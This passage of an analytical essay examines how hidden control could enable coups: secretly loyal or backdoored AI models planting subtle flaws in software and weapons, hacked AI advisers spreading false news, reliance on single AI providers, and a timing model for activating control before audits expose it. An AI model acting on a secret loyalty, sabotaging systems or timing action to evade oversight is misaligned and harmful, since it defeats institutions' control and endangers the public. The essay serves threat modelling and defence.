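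The last of the three conditions is the furthest from being fully met, because no army is known to have given AI systems the kind of command that Reeves's robots had in the Project Prometheus scenario. But a secretly loyal model that could write software would not have to wait for robots. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised programming model that adds subtle flaws to American software for nine months before its developer notices. The developer can then remove the model, but banks, government agencies and defence contractors are still running the programs it wrote.

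## Hidden access to infrastructure, placed in advance

If a compromised programming model leaves a flaw in a bank's software, anyone who knows where the flaw is can wait years before using it. This is one form of pre-positioned access, which is covert entry to a computer system that someone obtains and holds for later use. Human hackers, many working for governments, were obtaining such access long before AI could help them. Their record shows that unused access can last a long time, and that whoever discovers it will find it hard to tell what it is for.

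### Spying, sabotage and waiting

An intruder who is pre-positioning checks from time to time that his way into a network still works, restores it if it doesn't, and otherwise leaves the system alone. A spy, by contrast, uses the access continually to copy messages, designs or personal records, and a saboteur breaks something soon after getting in.

Spying, sabotage and preparation for later sabotage all begin in much the same way. The intruder studies the network, gets in through a weak point and obtains an administrator's password. With that password he can read files, delete them, or log out and wait, and he can change his mind later without breaking in again. Someone who has spent two years reading an electricity company's documents has probably also learned how to cut off the electricity. Investigators who find him can work out what he is able to do, but they can judge his intentions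 only from what he has done so far, which gives them little evidence if he has been waiting.

Officials have attributed different purposes to similar intrusions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were gaining long-term access to critical infrastructure networks to support espionage. Eighteen months earlier, CISA had warned of Chinese hackers with long-term access to American infrastructure, but concluded that ordinary spying did not explain their activity.

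### Volt Typhoon

That earlier warning concerned a group that security researchers call Volt Typhoon. Microsoft and the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) disclosed its activities in May 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to Bamber and Shelley's *Major Cyber Incident* (2026).

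By February 2024 US officials were more certain. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical services. It had entered the office networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, a Pacific island with many American military facilities. Some victims were small organisations with weak security that provided essential services to larger ones. In some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years. That puts the oldest intrusions in early 2019 or before, whereas Bamber and Shelley date the campaign from mid-2021.

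The agencies based their judgement on what the hackers took and where they tried to go. Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little except explore the network and return for up-to-date passwords. They did not copy the kind of data a spy would want. They probably copied one victim's account database from three servers over four years. They also looked for routes from the office network to the separate systems that run physical equipment. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second. CISA warned that such access could let them interfere with water and energy controls, or with the cooling of server rooms.

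To stay unnoticed, the group mostly used administrative tools that were already on the victims' computers, may have avoided logging in outside office hours, and deleted records of its activity. Those deletions weaken one part of the agencies' argument, because investigators can't be sure that no data left a network whose records are incomplete. The choice of targets is stronger evidence that the group was preparing for disruption. A water utility has few secrets that would keep a foreign government interested for five years, and a spy has little reason to approach the systems that control its pumps. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the group could cause disruption and was keeping that option open. It can't show whether anyone in Beijing had decided to use it.

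Chinese officials had usually blamed the campaign on a criminal group. But at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. According to SecurityWeek, the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the Americans took them as an admission and concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from involvement over Taiwan. If so, the access was useful to China even though no one had activated it, since a government can let its opponent know that it has footholds while hiding where they are.

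### What is known in 2025 and 2026

The US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment, quoted by MeriTalk, again described a campaign to "preposition access" for attacks during a crisis or conflict. Dragos, a company that investigates intrusions into industrial systems, found that Volt Typhoon kept attacking US utilities through 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos's report suggests that investigators may never find many of the breaches. BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* criticises the intelligence community's 2026 assessment for not naming Volt Typhoon. The official assessment still ranks China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities.

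In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecommunications company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon had concealed its traffic since late 2023. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, explains that the group connects to its targets through chains of hijacked routers and other devices. Sessions last about four hours on average, and the group can build a new chain in under two minutes. It relied more on these chains after US authorities broke up an older network of hijacked devices in early 2024. The authorities cannot easily do the same again because there is no longer a single network to take down.

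Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, defence contractors, government bodies and organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services. Sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that Energy Department facilities were also affected. The researchers say their count is incomplete, and it does not show how many of these organisations the group could have disrupted.

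Officials and analysts still describe Volt Typhoon's purpose differently. CISA and foreign partners said in an April 2026 advisory that groups such as Volt Typhoon use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Bamber and Shelley call the whole campaign espionage but also report the assessment that it was preparation for disruption.

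The same ambiguity affects a case from August 2026, when US authorities seized the hacking tools of a group funded by the Chinese government. The group had gone undetected in highly sensitive networks for more than eight years, according to Kapko's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (2026). Two days later, Jones's *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026) described what was probably the same operation and listed power companies among its targets. Even if the group was only spying, it may have had much of the access a saboteur would need.

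Volt Typhoon has left its access largely unused. The security company Dataminr describes the impacts as "essentially non-existent to date". The campaign therefore meets three of the four conditions for latent control, since the group accumulated its access over years, concealed it and held it back. The fourth condition, that one decision would be enough to activate the access, is less clearly met. In many networks the hackers had reached the office computers but not the machinery, so they would have needed to do more work before they could shut anything down.

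### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

An attacker can also hide access inside a product that the target chooses to buy. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Two-way radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including at least two children, and injured around 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

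According to news reports, Israeli intelligence used front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers and radios with explosives hidden inside. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. It had owned some of the radios for years, and Israel reportedly used them during that time to listen to Hezbollah's conversations. A Hezbollah technician who discovered only the eavesdropping would have thought the radios were only a spying tool.

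Officials later told reporters that Israel acted when it did partly because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the devices, much as Egypt's Free Officers had hurried their coup because they feared arrest.

The pager operation followed the same pattern as the power grabs described here, although it was an act of war and Israel neither sought nor gained authority over Hezbollah's members or Lebanon. Hezbollah took security very seriously, yet it handed the devices out to its own members and the operation worked. Someone seizing a state would also need at least some soldiers and officials to keep working for them afterwards.

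### One flaw in many weapons

The best-documented cases of pre-positioned access involve governments preparing for conflict with other countries. A domestic plotter might have an advantage over these governments, because the head of an intelligence agency or a defence contractor may already have lawful access to the systems he wants to control.

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a president hacks an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with AI-controlled robots. If he had found or planted the necessary flaws long before he broke in, and kept them in reserve, he would have had pre-positioned access. Davidson and colleagues think armies are already vulnerable to hackers, but that military AI is not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to make a coup possible.

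Breaking into enough different systems at once may be more plausible than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a small group with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could discover many flaws at the same time. Second, the systems might share flaws. If one project's AI became much better than any other at military research, it might design most of an army's weapons. Working in a hurry, it could reuse the same techniques and software in most of them, so a few vulnerabilities would be enough to compromise the majority.

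Shared flaws matter so much to a plotter because they raise his chance of getting into every weapons system at once. Suppose he has an even chance of breaking into any one of ten systems. If the ten have nothing in common, he can expect to get into about five, but his chance of getting into all ten is only about one in a thousand. If they all contain the same component and he attacks through it, he has an even chance of getting into all ten. The average is still five, but he is no longer likely to start a coup against an army that is still half working. However, a single repair could shut him out of everything.

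The flaws could also be deliberate. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if an army inspects its weapons much more closely than the AI that designs them, a secretly loyal AI might be unable to make the weapons loyal too, but could still insert subtle bugs. An inspector who found one could easily take it for an ordinary mistake. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how tampered training data and model files can make coding agents carry out malicious actions. Hiding a flaw in a weapon through years of testing would be far harder.

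Buying from several suppliers can protect an army only if their products really are different. Davidson and colleagues point out that many defence contractors may use the leading project's AI because they cannot compete without it. An army might then believe it had five independent suppliers when all five had the same flaws.

### Disabling forces and commanding them

Many kinds of fault will disable a robot, but an attacker who wants to command it has to make it accept his orders and reject its owner's, even while engineers try to take it back. A flaw that lets him disable the robot may therefore not let him command it. Access to civilian infrastructure has the same limit, since someone who can cut off a city's electricity cannot use the power station to make a legislature pass a law.

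Disrupting infrastructure does not by itself make anyone obey the attacker. During a blackout, soldiers still answer to their officers and ministers still hold their posts, and people who suspect sabotage may rally to the government. This is a serious objection to treating hidden access as a route to power.

A plotter with a small force of his own may only need everyone else to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues note that hacking might keep military AI systems out of a coup even if he could not take them over. Human units can be just as easy to stop. In Seoul in 1979, one battalion turned back after its colonel radioed his commander and got no answer. Someone with access to an army's communications could try to cut every loyal unit off from its commanders at once.

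He could also send false information. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of senior officials hacks the system so that it tells all of them at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has already succeeded. Officers in other units do nothing because they think everyone else has accepted the coup, so the group occupies the main government buildings without serious opposition, and without disabling or commanding those units.

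Disruption can even produce obedience to a leader who is already in office. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who justifies taking emergency powers by pointing to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure that people attribute to a foreign power. Publicity about campaigns like Volt Typhoon would make that accusation easier to believe.

In all these cases the plotter also has troops, machines or an office, and hidden access makes them more effective. With hidden access alone, he could cause a great deal of damage and still be no closer to governing. Disruption is also hard to confine to the other side. In July 2016, cutting off Turkey's mobile networks might have kept President Erdoğan from appearing on television by phone. But the rebel units were already struggling to communicate with one another, and losing the networks could have hurt them more than the government.

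## Dependence on a single AI provider

A company that supplies a ministry with AI already has a connection to the ministry's computers under its contract, so it doesn't have to break into them as a hacker would. Officials may use its models to draft orders, analyse intelligence and process payments. Even when all of this is lawful and public, it can let the company's executives disrupt the ministry's work with one instruction to their engineers.

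The ministry knows about this reliance, so the reliance alone is not latent control. It becomes latent control if the executives secretly decide that they would use it to help someone take power. An auditor who inspected the contract and the software would find nothing wrong, because the executives are hiding only their willingness.

A provider could withdraw the service, degrade it or steer the advice it gives. If it withdraws the service, officials notice within minutes and know whom to blame. If it degrades the service, perhaps by quietly sending hard questions to a weaker model, officials may spend days looking for a technical fault. If it steers the advice, the service seems to run normally while its answers favour one side, for example by exaggerating the danger of calling out loyal troops. The provider might only need to change the standing instructions the model receives with each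 question, rather than train a secret loyalty into the model.

### Measuring dependence in days

A provider has leverage over an institution when replacing the provider takes longer than a crisis lasts. Suppose a ministry needs 90 days to choose a new supplier, check its security, move data, rewrite the software that connects to the old service and retrain staff. If the provider cuts off the service at the start of a five-day crisis and the ministry starts switching at once, it will still be 85 days from finishing when the crisis ends. Even if the ministry could switch in ten days, the new service would not be running in time.

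A second contract may not help either if nobody has used it. Switching might take 30 days, because the ministry would still have to move its data and complete security checks. If it instead kept a current copy of its data with the second supplier, gave that supplier a tenth of the daily work and regularly practised moving the rest, a full switch might take six hours. A cut-off would then disrupt its work for six hours out of 120, or 5 percent of the crisis. An executive who knew about the drills would also have less reason to threaten a cut-off.

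The second supplier must be independent of the first and have enough spare capacity to take over its work. Two AI companies that rent the same data centres could fail together. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Six hours may still be too slow during a coup, since Egypt's Free Officers took Cairo in one night. For the few functions that matter most in those hours, such as passing orders to loyal units, the ministry would need to run both suppliers' systems all the time or have staff who can do the work without AI.

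*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) describes how Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent company, failed after losing its suppliers. When the United States and Britain imposed sanctions in 2022, other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt that April although it was solvent.

### Starlink in Ukraine

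The Ukrainian army's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a clear example of dependence on one provider, though Starlink is not an AI service. Roulette, Bryan-Low and Balmforth (2025), in *Musk cuts Starlink access during Ukraine counteroffensive*, reported that Musk gave an order in late September 2022 that disrupted a Ukrainian offensive. He told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reported that surveillance drones went dark and that artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets.

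Three unnamed people described the order, so the details and Musk's reasons remain uncertain. If their account is correct, Musk interrupted an army's communications with a single order, and the press did not report it for almost three years.

In February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces, who had also been using Starlink, after Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to block their terminals. The company switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by his ministry, according to The Star (2026). The Star dates the change to 1 February, while OSW dates it to 5 February.

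*‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer who said the Russians had alternatives to Starlink but "just need time to expand their use". Their dependence on Starlink lasted until they had expanded those alternatives. The early effects were mixed. The Star reported fewer assaults and some Russian retreats east of Zaporizhzhia, while OSW described worse Russian communications but also Russian gains around Kupiansk, in the north-east.

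### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info.

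Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his account, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the ICC. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. The company later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft's 2025 statement could be true even if the company disconnected Khan, since one official can lose an account while the court keeps its service.

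The court risked losing more than one account. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Trump was considering sanctions on the whole institution, and Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to twenty years in prison. A source told Justice Info that sanctions on the court would affect its payroll, security and catering as well as its email. Staff had already begun backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court.

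On 31 October 2025, almost nine months after the sanctions on Khan, the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, a German open-source package. The court was still using Microsoft products in 2026. The switch also leaves the prosecutor's evidence in systems from other American companies, including a document-review service from Chicago-based Relativity.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

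The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) began with conditions that the company stated openly. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the two were negotiating a $200 million contract and that the Pentagon refused to let a private contractor set any limits.

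The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies from countries it considers adversaries. Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, but that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

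Anthropic is challenging a separate designation, made under a different law, before an appeals court in Washington. In April, the court declined to suspend that designation while the case continues. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has insisted that Anthropic is still a designated risk despite a federal judge's ruling to the contrary.

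The case suggests roughly how long a large institution takes to switch AI providers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But Michael said in June that the department was only about two-thirds of the way through its transition, MeriTalk reported. If the work began in early March and continued at the same pace, the whole transition would take four to six months. The Pentagon might have moved faster in an emergency, but probably not within five days.

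A provider's leverage can also work against a power grab. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance is an obstacle to a leader who wants to use it on his opponents. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies include rules against assisting coups in their government contracts and enforce those rules technically. A government can escape such rules more easily if it can replace the company. A second supplier therefore protects a ministry from disruption by its main provider, but could also help a minister get around a provider that refuses an unlawful request.

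### The state's leverage over the provider

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control, effective immediately, ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

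A senior government official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

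The government also gained influence over who could use the models. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that the government controlled which companies got access when it partially lifted the ban in late June, and that OpenAI agreed to let it screen the users of a new model. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice, although the framework for testing new models is officially voluntary. The administration had not published that framework when Conner wrote in October.

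Some of the service came back in a reduced form. According to RANE (2026), Fable 5 would hand certain routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this change, but a provider that made it secretly, and for only one customer, would be degrading that customer's service.

A head of state with this kind of authority might not need a willing accomplice inside an AI company. He could order the company to stop serving a court or an opposition-run regional government, and it would face penalties if it refused. Because the authority is public, it is not latent control, just as an openly held emergency power is not, but a secret plan to use it during a disputed election would count as latent control.

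Other governments can do much the same. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. Christakis found no public evidence that European officials had ordered this. The sanctions rules treat services as economic resources, and he thinks Microsoft probably suspended service as a precaution to avoid breaking them.

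### One adviser for most of the officers

The scenario from Davidson and colleagues in which hackers use an AI adviser to spread false news of a successful coup also involves dependence on one provider. The army can choose from several suppliers, but most officers use the same adviser because it is the best. As tension with a foreign rival rises, some senior officials conclude that the civilian government will endanger the country. They include the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, who use them to break into the adviser.

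The plotters' false message that the coup is already accepted works because an officer's decision to resist depends on what he expects others to do. Suppose 100 commanders oppose the coup, but each will act only if he expects at least 30 others to join him. If all of them get this message from a hacked AI adviser and believe it, each expects to be alone and stays in barracks. If 40 of them use a different system that the plotters have not hacked, and know that the others do too, each can count on 39 allies and will act. If only 20 use it, each can count on only 19, and nobody acts.

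Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Their own scenario suggests that this is not enough, because officers who are free to choose will mostly pick the best product. An army would have to assign some officers to a weaker one. Unlike a second supplier of an ordinary service, a second AI adviser can protect the army without officers switching to it, because comparing its answers with the first adviser's could be enough to reveal that something is wrong.

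Officers would also have telephones and television. Turkey's prime minister was on air just over an hour after the 2016 coup attempt began. The scenario's plotters would have to cut off these sources, or finish before officers compared what they had heard. They would also need officers to trust the adviser about events in their own capital, and people who use a system to plan exercises may not believe what it tells them about a coup. The scenario is a paragraph long and discusses neither problem.

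### Would a provider dare to use its leverage?

Dependence is much easier to see than a secret loyalty or a hidden flaw, so a government should have time to reduce it, though the ICC's experience suggests that seeing it is not enough. The court's reliance on American technology was "no secret", according to the Justice Info article. But Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar in 2013, recalled that nobody then discussed the nationality of its suppliers, and that member states were refusing to increase its budget. A tested second supplier costs money every year and may never be needed.

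Providers also have a strong commercial reason not to cut off customers. Milward told MPs that if Microsoft did so willingly, "we would not have a business for very long". He said the company was prepared to defend government customers in US courts. Christakis agrees that suspensions of core digital services have been rare and narrow. Legal pressure can also get services restored quickly. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days, just before a scheduled hearing.

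But companies do sometimes cut off powerful customers by choice. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in The Guardian. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that, like every company, Microsoft decides what to offer its customers. Lost revenue and lawsuits would deter an executive less if he expected to be sharing power with the new government by next year, rather than facing the same customers and judges. He would still need employees to disable a parliament's systems during a coup, and they might refuse, unless AI agents had taken over their jobs.

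The availability of substitutes is a better reason for doubt. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government struggled to keep Anthropic's models off the market while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Substitutes can't fully explain why the controls ended, because the government lifted them only after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

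Open-weight models are the most useful backup if a provider cuts off access, because an institution can run them on its own computers and the developer cannot switch them off. Even a model somewhat weaker than the ministry's usual one would probably be good enough to draft letters or process payments.

But a good substitute still takes time to install. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model on the first day of a crisis has to find computers to run it on and connect it to the ministry's data and software, which could take most of the 90 days. If automated AI research brings progress as rapid as Davidson thinks possible, an army could also find that even a model a few months old is a poor replacement.

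## When and how hidden control is put to use

A plotter can prepare slowly and correct mistakes along the way, but activation happens in public, is often over within hours, and rarely allows a second attempt. The plotter has to pick the moment, get the order to everyone who must carry it out, and have them obey it while the government is telling them not to, all of which can fail despite good preparation.

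### Soldiers back the side they expect to win

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed coup participants for 300 hours and compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), and rejects the idea that it is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, and nobody wants to be on the losing side. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported.

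Before a coup, even soldiers who dislike the government obey it, because they expect other soldiers to arrest anyone who doesn't. Plotters have to change that expectation. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable", which is why plotters seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* describes another method from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others have agreed.

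Almost 70 percent of coups led from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with just over 40 percent of those led from the middle and under 30 percent of those led from the bottom, according to Singh's figures in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can control what other officers hear.

Orbach accepts Singh's general theory but objects that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana, and that Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In February 1936 rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to crush the revolt, and nobody who mattered could support it any longer. The outcome fits Singh's theory better than Orbach suggests, since an order that everyone expects everyone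 else to obey also settles who will win. But it shows that plotters can't create whatever expectation they like.

### Machines that need no persuading

Each copy of a secretly loyal AI model would follow the plotter's order, whatever it expected the other copies to do. According to Singh, King Juan Carlos defeated a coup in Spain in 1981 by condemning it on television in his military uniform. A speech like that would have no effect on robots loyal to the plotters.

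The plotter would still have to deal with everyone they did not control. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that 10 percent of an army's AI systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction would help whichever side moved first in a coup, though a designer might well think it was the safe response when a system cannot tell who its lawful commander is.

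Copies of one model also tend to fail together. If each of a thousand officers independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying, the plotter can expect about 800 to obey. If a thousand copies of a model all respond alike and the order has an 80 percent chance of working, there is a 20 percent chance that none will obey.

Copies that share a loyalty still need a common signal to act at the same time. If each one decides for itself when to act, some will see an opportunity before others do, and the first to move could expose the rest. The Portuguese captains used such a signal when they arranged for a radio station to play a particular song.

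### The plot of 20 July 1944

The German officers who tried to kill Adolf Hitler on 20 July 1944 wanted to end a criminal dictatorship, but activating their plan was as hard for them as for any other plotters. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) describes their preparations. General Friedrich Olbricht ran a reserve army office in Berlin, which had a secret plan, code-named Valkyrie, to mobilise reinforcements quickly. From 1942 he extended it to cover unrest inside Germany. Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg then adapted it for a coup. Every Friday the commanders of the military districts reported the strength of their Valkyrie units, so the conspirators knew which troops they could mobilise with a single teleprinter message.

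The plans were complete by early 1944, but the conspirators still had no assassin. On 1 July Stauffenberg gained access to Hitler's daily briefings and decided to kill him himself. He let three chances pass that month because Hermann Göring and Heinrich Himmler, whom he also meant to kill, were absent. Meanwhile the authorities had arrested two conspirators, one in January and another in July.

Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at 12.42 pm but only wounded Hitler. Olbricht's office did not start Valkyrie until about 4 pm, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. Stauffenberg had to plant the bomb in East Prussia and then run the coup in Berlin, and he did not get back until 5 pm. Most districts received the orders late, at the same time as contrary orders from Hitler's headquarters.

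The conspirators had needed to keep that headquarters from communicating. An ally there cut its communications, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The July 20, 1944, Plot to Assassinate Adolf Hitler*, but HistoryNet attributes the blackout to Hitler himself. Either way, the blackout ended too soon. The conspirators also failed to take the radio stations. Orbach writes that many officers were at first influenced by assurances that the whole army had joined the coup, but that even supporters began to desert after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. At 9.05 pm Stauffenberg was still telling the districts that Hitler was dead.

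Some of the orders worked. In Paris, the army put the Gestapo and the SS out of action for several hours. In Berlin, troops under Major Otto Ernst Remer followed a conspirator's orders until Hitler personally told Remer to stop the coup. His troops then surrounded the conspirators' headquarters.

Jander thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on officers obeying any order sent through the proper channels. German soldiers had sworn a personal oath to Hitler, and his death would have released them from it. The conspirators' control over the army therefore depended on killing him, and years of work on Valkyrie could not guarantee his death.

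### A simple model of when to act

Waiting helps a plotter while his control is still growing, but it also gives other people more time to discover him. A short calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that an attempt made after t years of preparation succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−gt), where g is the rate at which control grows. This probability starts at zero, rises quickly, and then levels off towards certainty. Suppose also that the risk of exposure is constant at a yearly rate h, so that the chance of staying hidden for t years is e^(−ht). The plotter has to stay hidden and then succeed, so his overall chance is the product:

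P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − e^(−gt))

P(t) is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives g·e^(−gt) = h·(1 − e^(−gt)). The best time to act is therefore:

t* = (1/g) × ln(1 + g/h)

He should wait as long as another month raises his chance of success by a larger proportion than the risk of exposure in that month. The values in the table are illustrative. An exposure rate of 0.1 means just under a 10 percent chance of discovery in any one year, and a rate of 0.5 means about 39 percent.

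| Growth rate g | Exposure rate h | Best time to act | Exposed first | Acts and fails | Acts and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 years | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 5.0 years | 39% | 17% | 43% |

If defenders raise the exposure rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the plotter acts more than two years sooner and his chance of success falls from 58 to 25 percent. But the chance of a failed attempt doubles because he is less ready when he acts. Failed coups can be bloody. Halving the growth rate, for instance by limiting how much authority any one AI system receives, also lowers his chance of success and makes him wait longer, which gives investigators more time.

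The model leaves out a great deal. Real plotters don't know g or h. Control may grow in jumps, such as when an army buys a new system, and it may also shrink. The chance of success may never get close to certainty, however long the plotter prepares. A growing conspiracy is probably easier to discover than a small one, so h would rise over time. The model also leaves out the consequences of failure, which might deter the plotter from ever acting.

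Another omission is that some moments to act are much better than others. The Libyan officers moved while their king was abroad, a date they could not have worked out from their own strength alone. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this choice for a government that knows of a secret flaw in a rival's computers. The stakes vary at random each year, and the government decides whether they are high enough to justify using the flaw. The decision also depends on stealth, the probability that the flaw will still be usable next year if the government uses it now, and persistence, the same probability if the government waits.

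"Timing of Cyber Conflict" finds that waiting to use a software flaw makes more sense when the flaw is unlikely to stay usable after use (low stealth), likely to stay usable if held back (high persistence), and when very high stakes arise only rarely. In the paper's main example, if persistence is only 10 percent, the best policy is to use the flaw at once, however little is at stake. The paper suggests that this helps explain Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its makers were under pressure to use it soon.

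Someone planning to seize a state has almost no stealth, since the attempt reveals the control, and the stakes are extremely uneven. How long he waits therefore depends mainly on persistence, the chance that the control will stay usable if he holds it back. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), Axelrod studied the same problem for spies, broken codes and double agents. He warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. Officials may likewise be too confident about how an AI system will behave in a major crisis because it has behaved well in many minor ones.

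### When plotters cannot wait

Plotters often have to act before the best moment because they expect to lose their control soon. Such forced activations include the coup by Egypt's Free Officers in 1952 and the attempt by Turkish officers in 2016, who expected to be arrested the next morning, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*.

In the timing model, even a small added risk of discovery can give a plotter reason to act early. Suppose a plotter with a growth rate of 0.5 and an exposure rate of 0.1 is still hidden after two years. His chance of success is 63 percent if he acts now and 71 percent if he plans to wait for the best date. He then learns that auditors will examine his AI systems next week. If they have more than about an 11 percent chance of finding him, he does better to act before they arrive.

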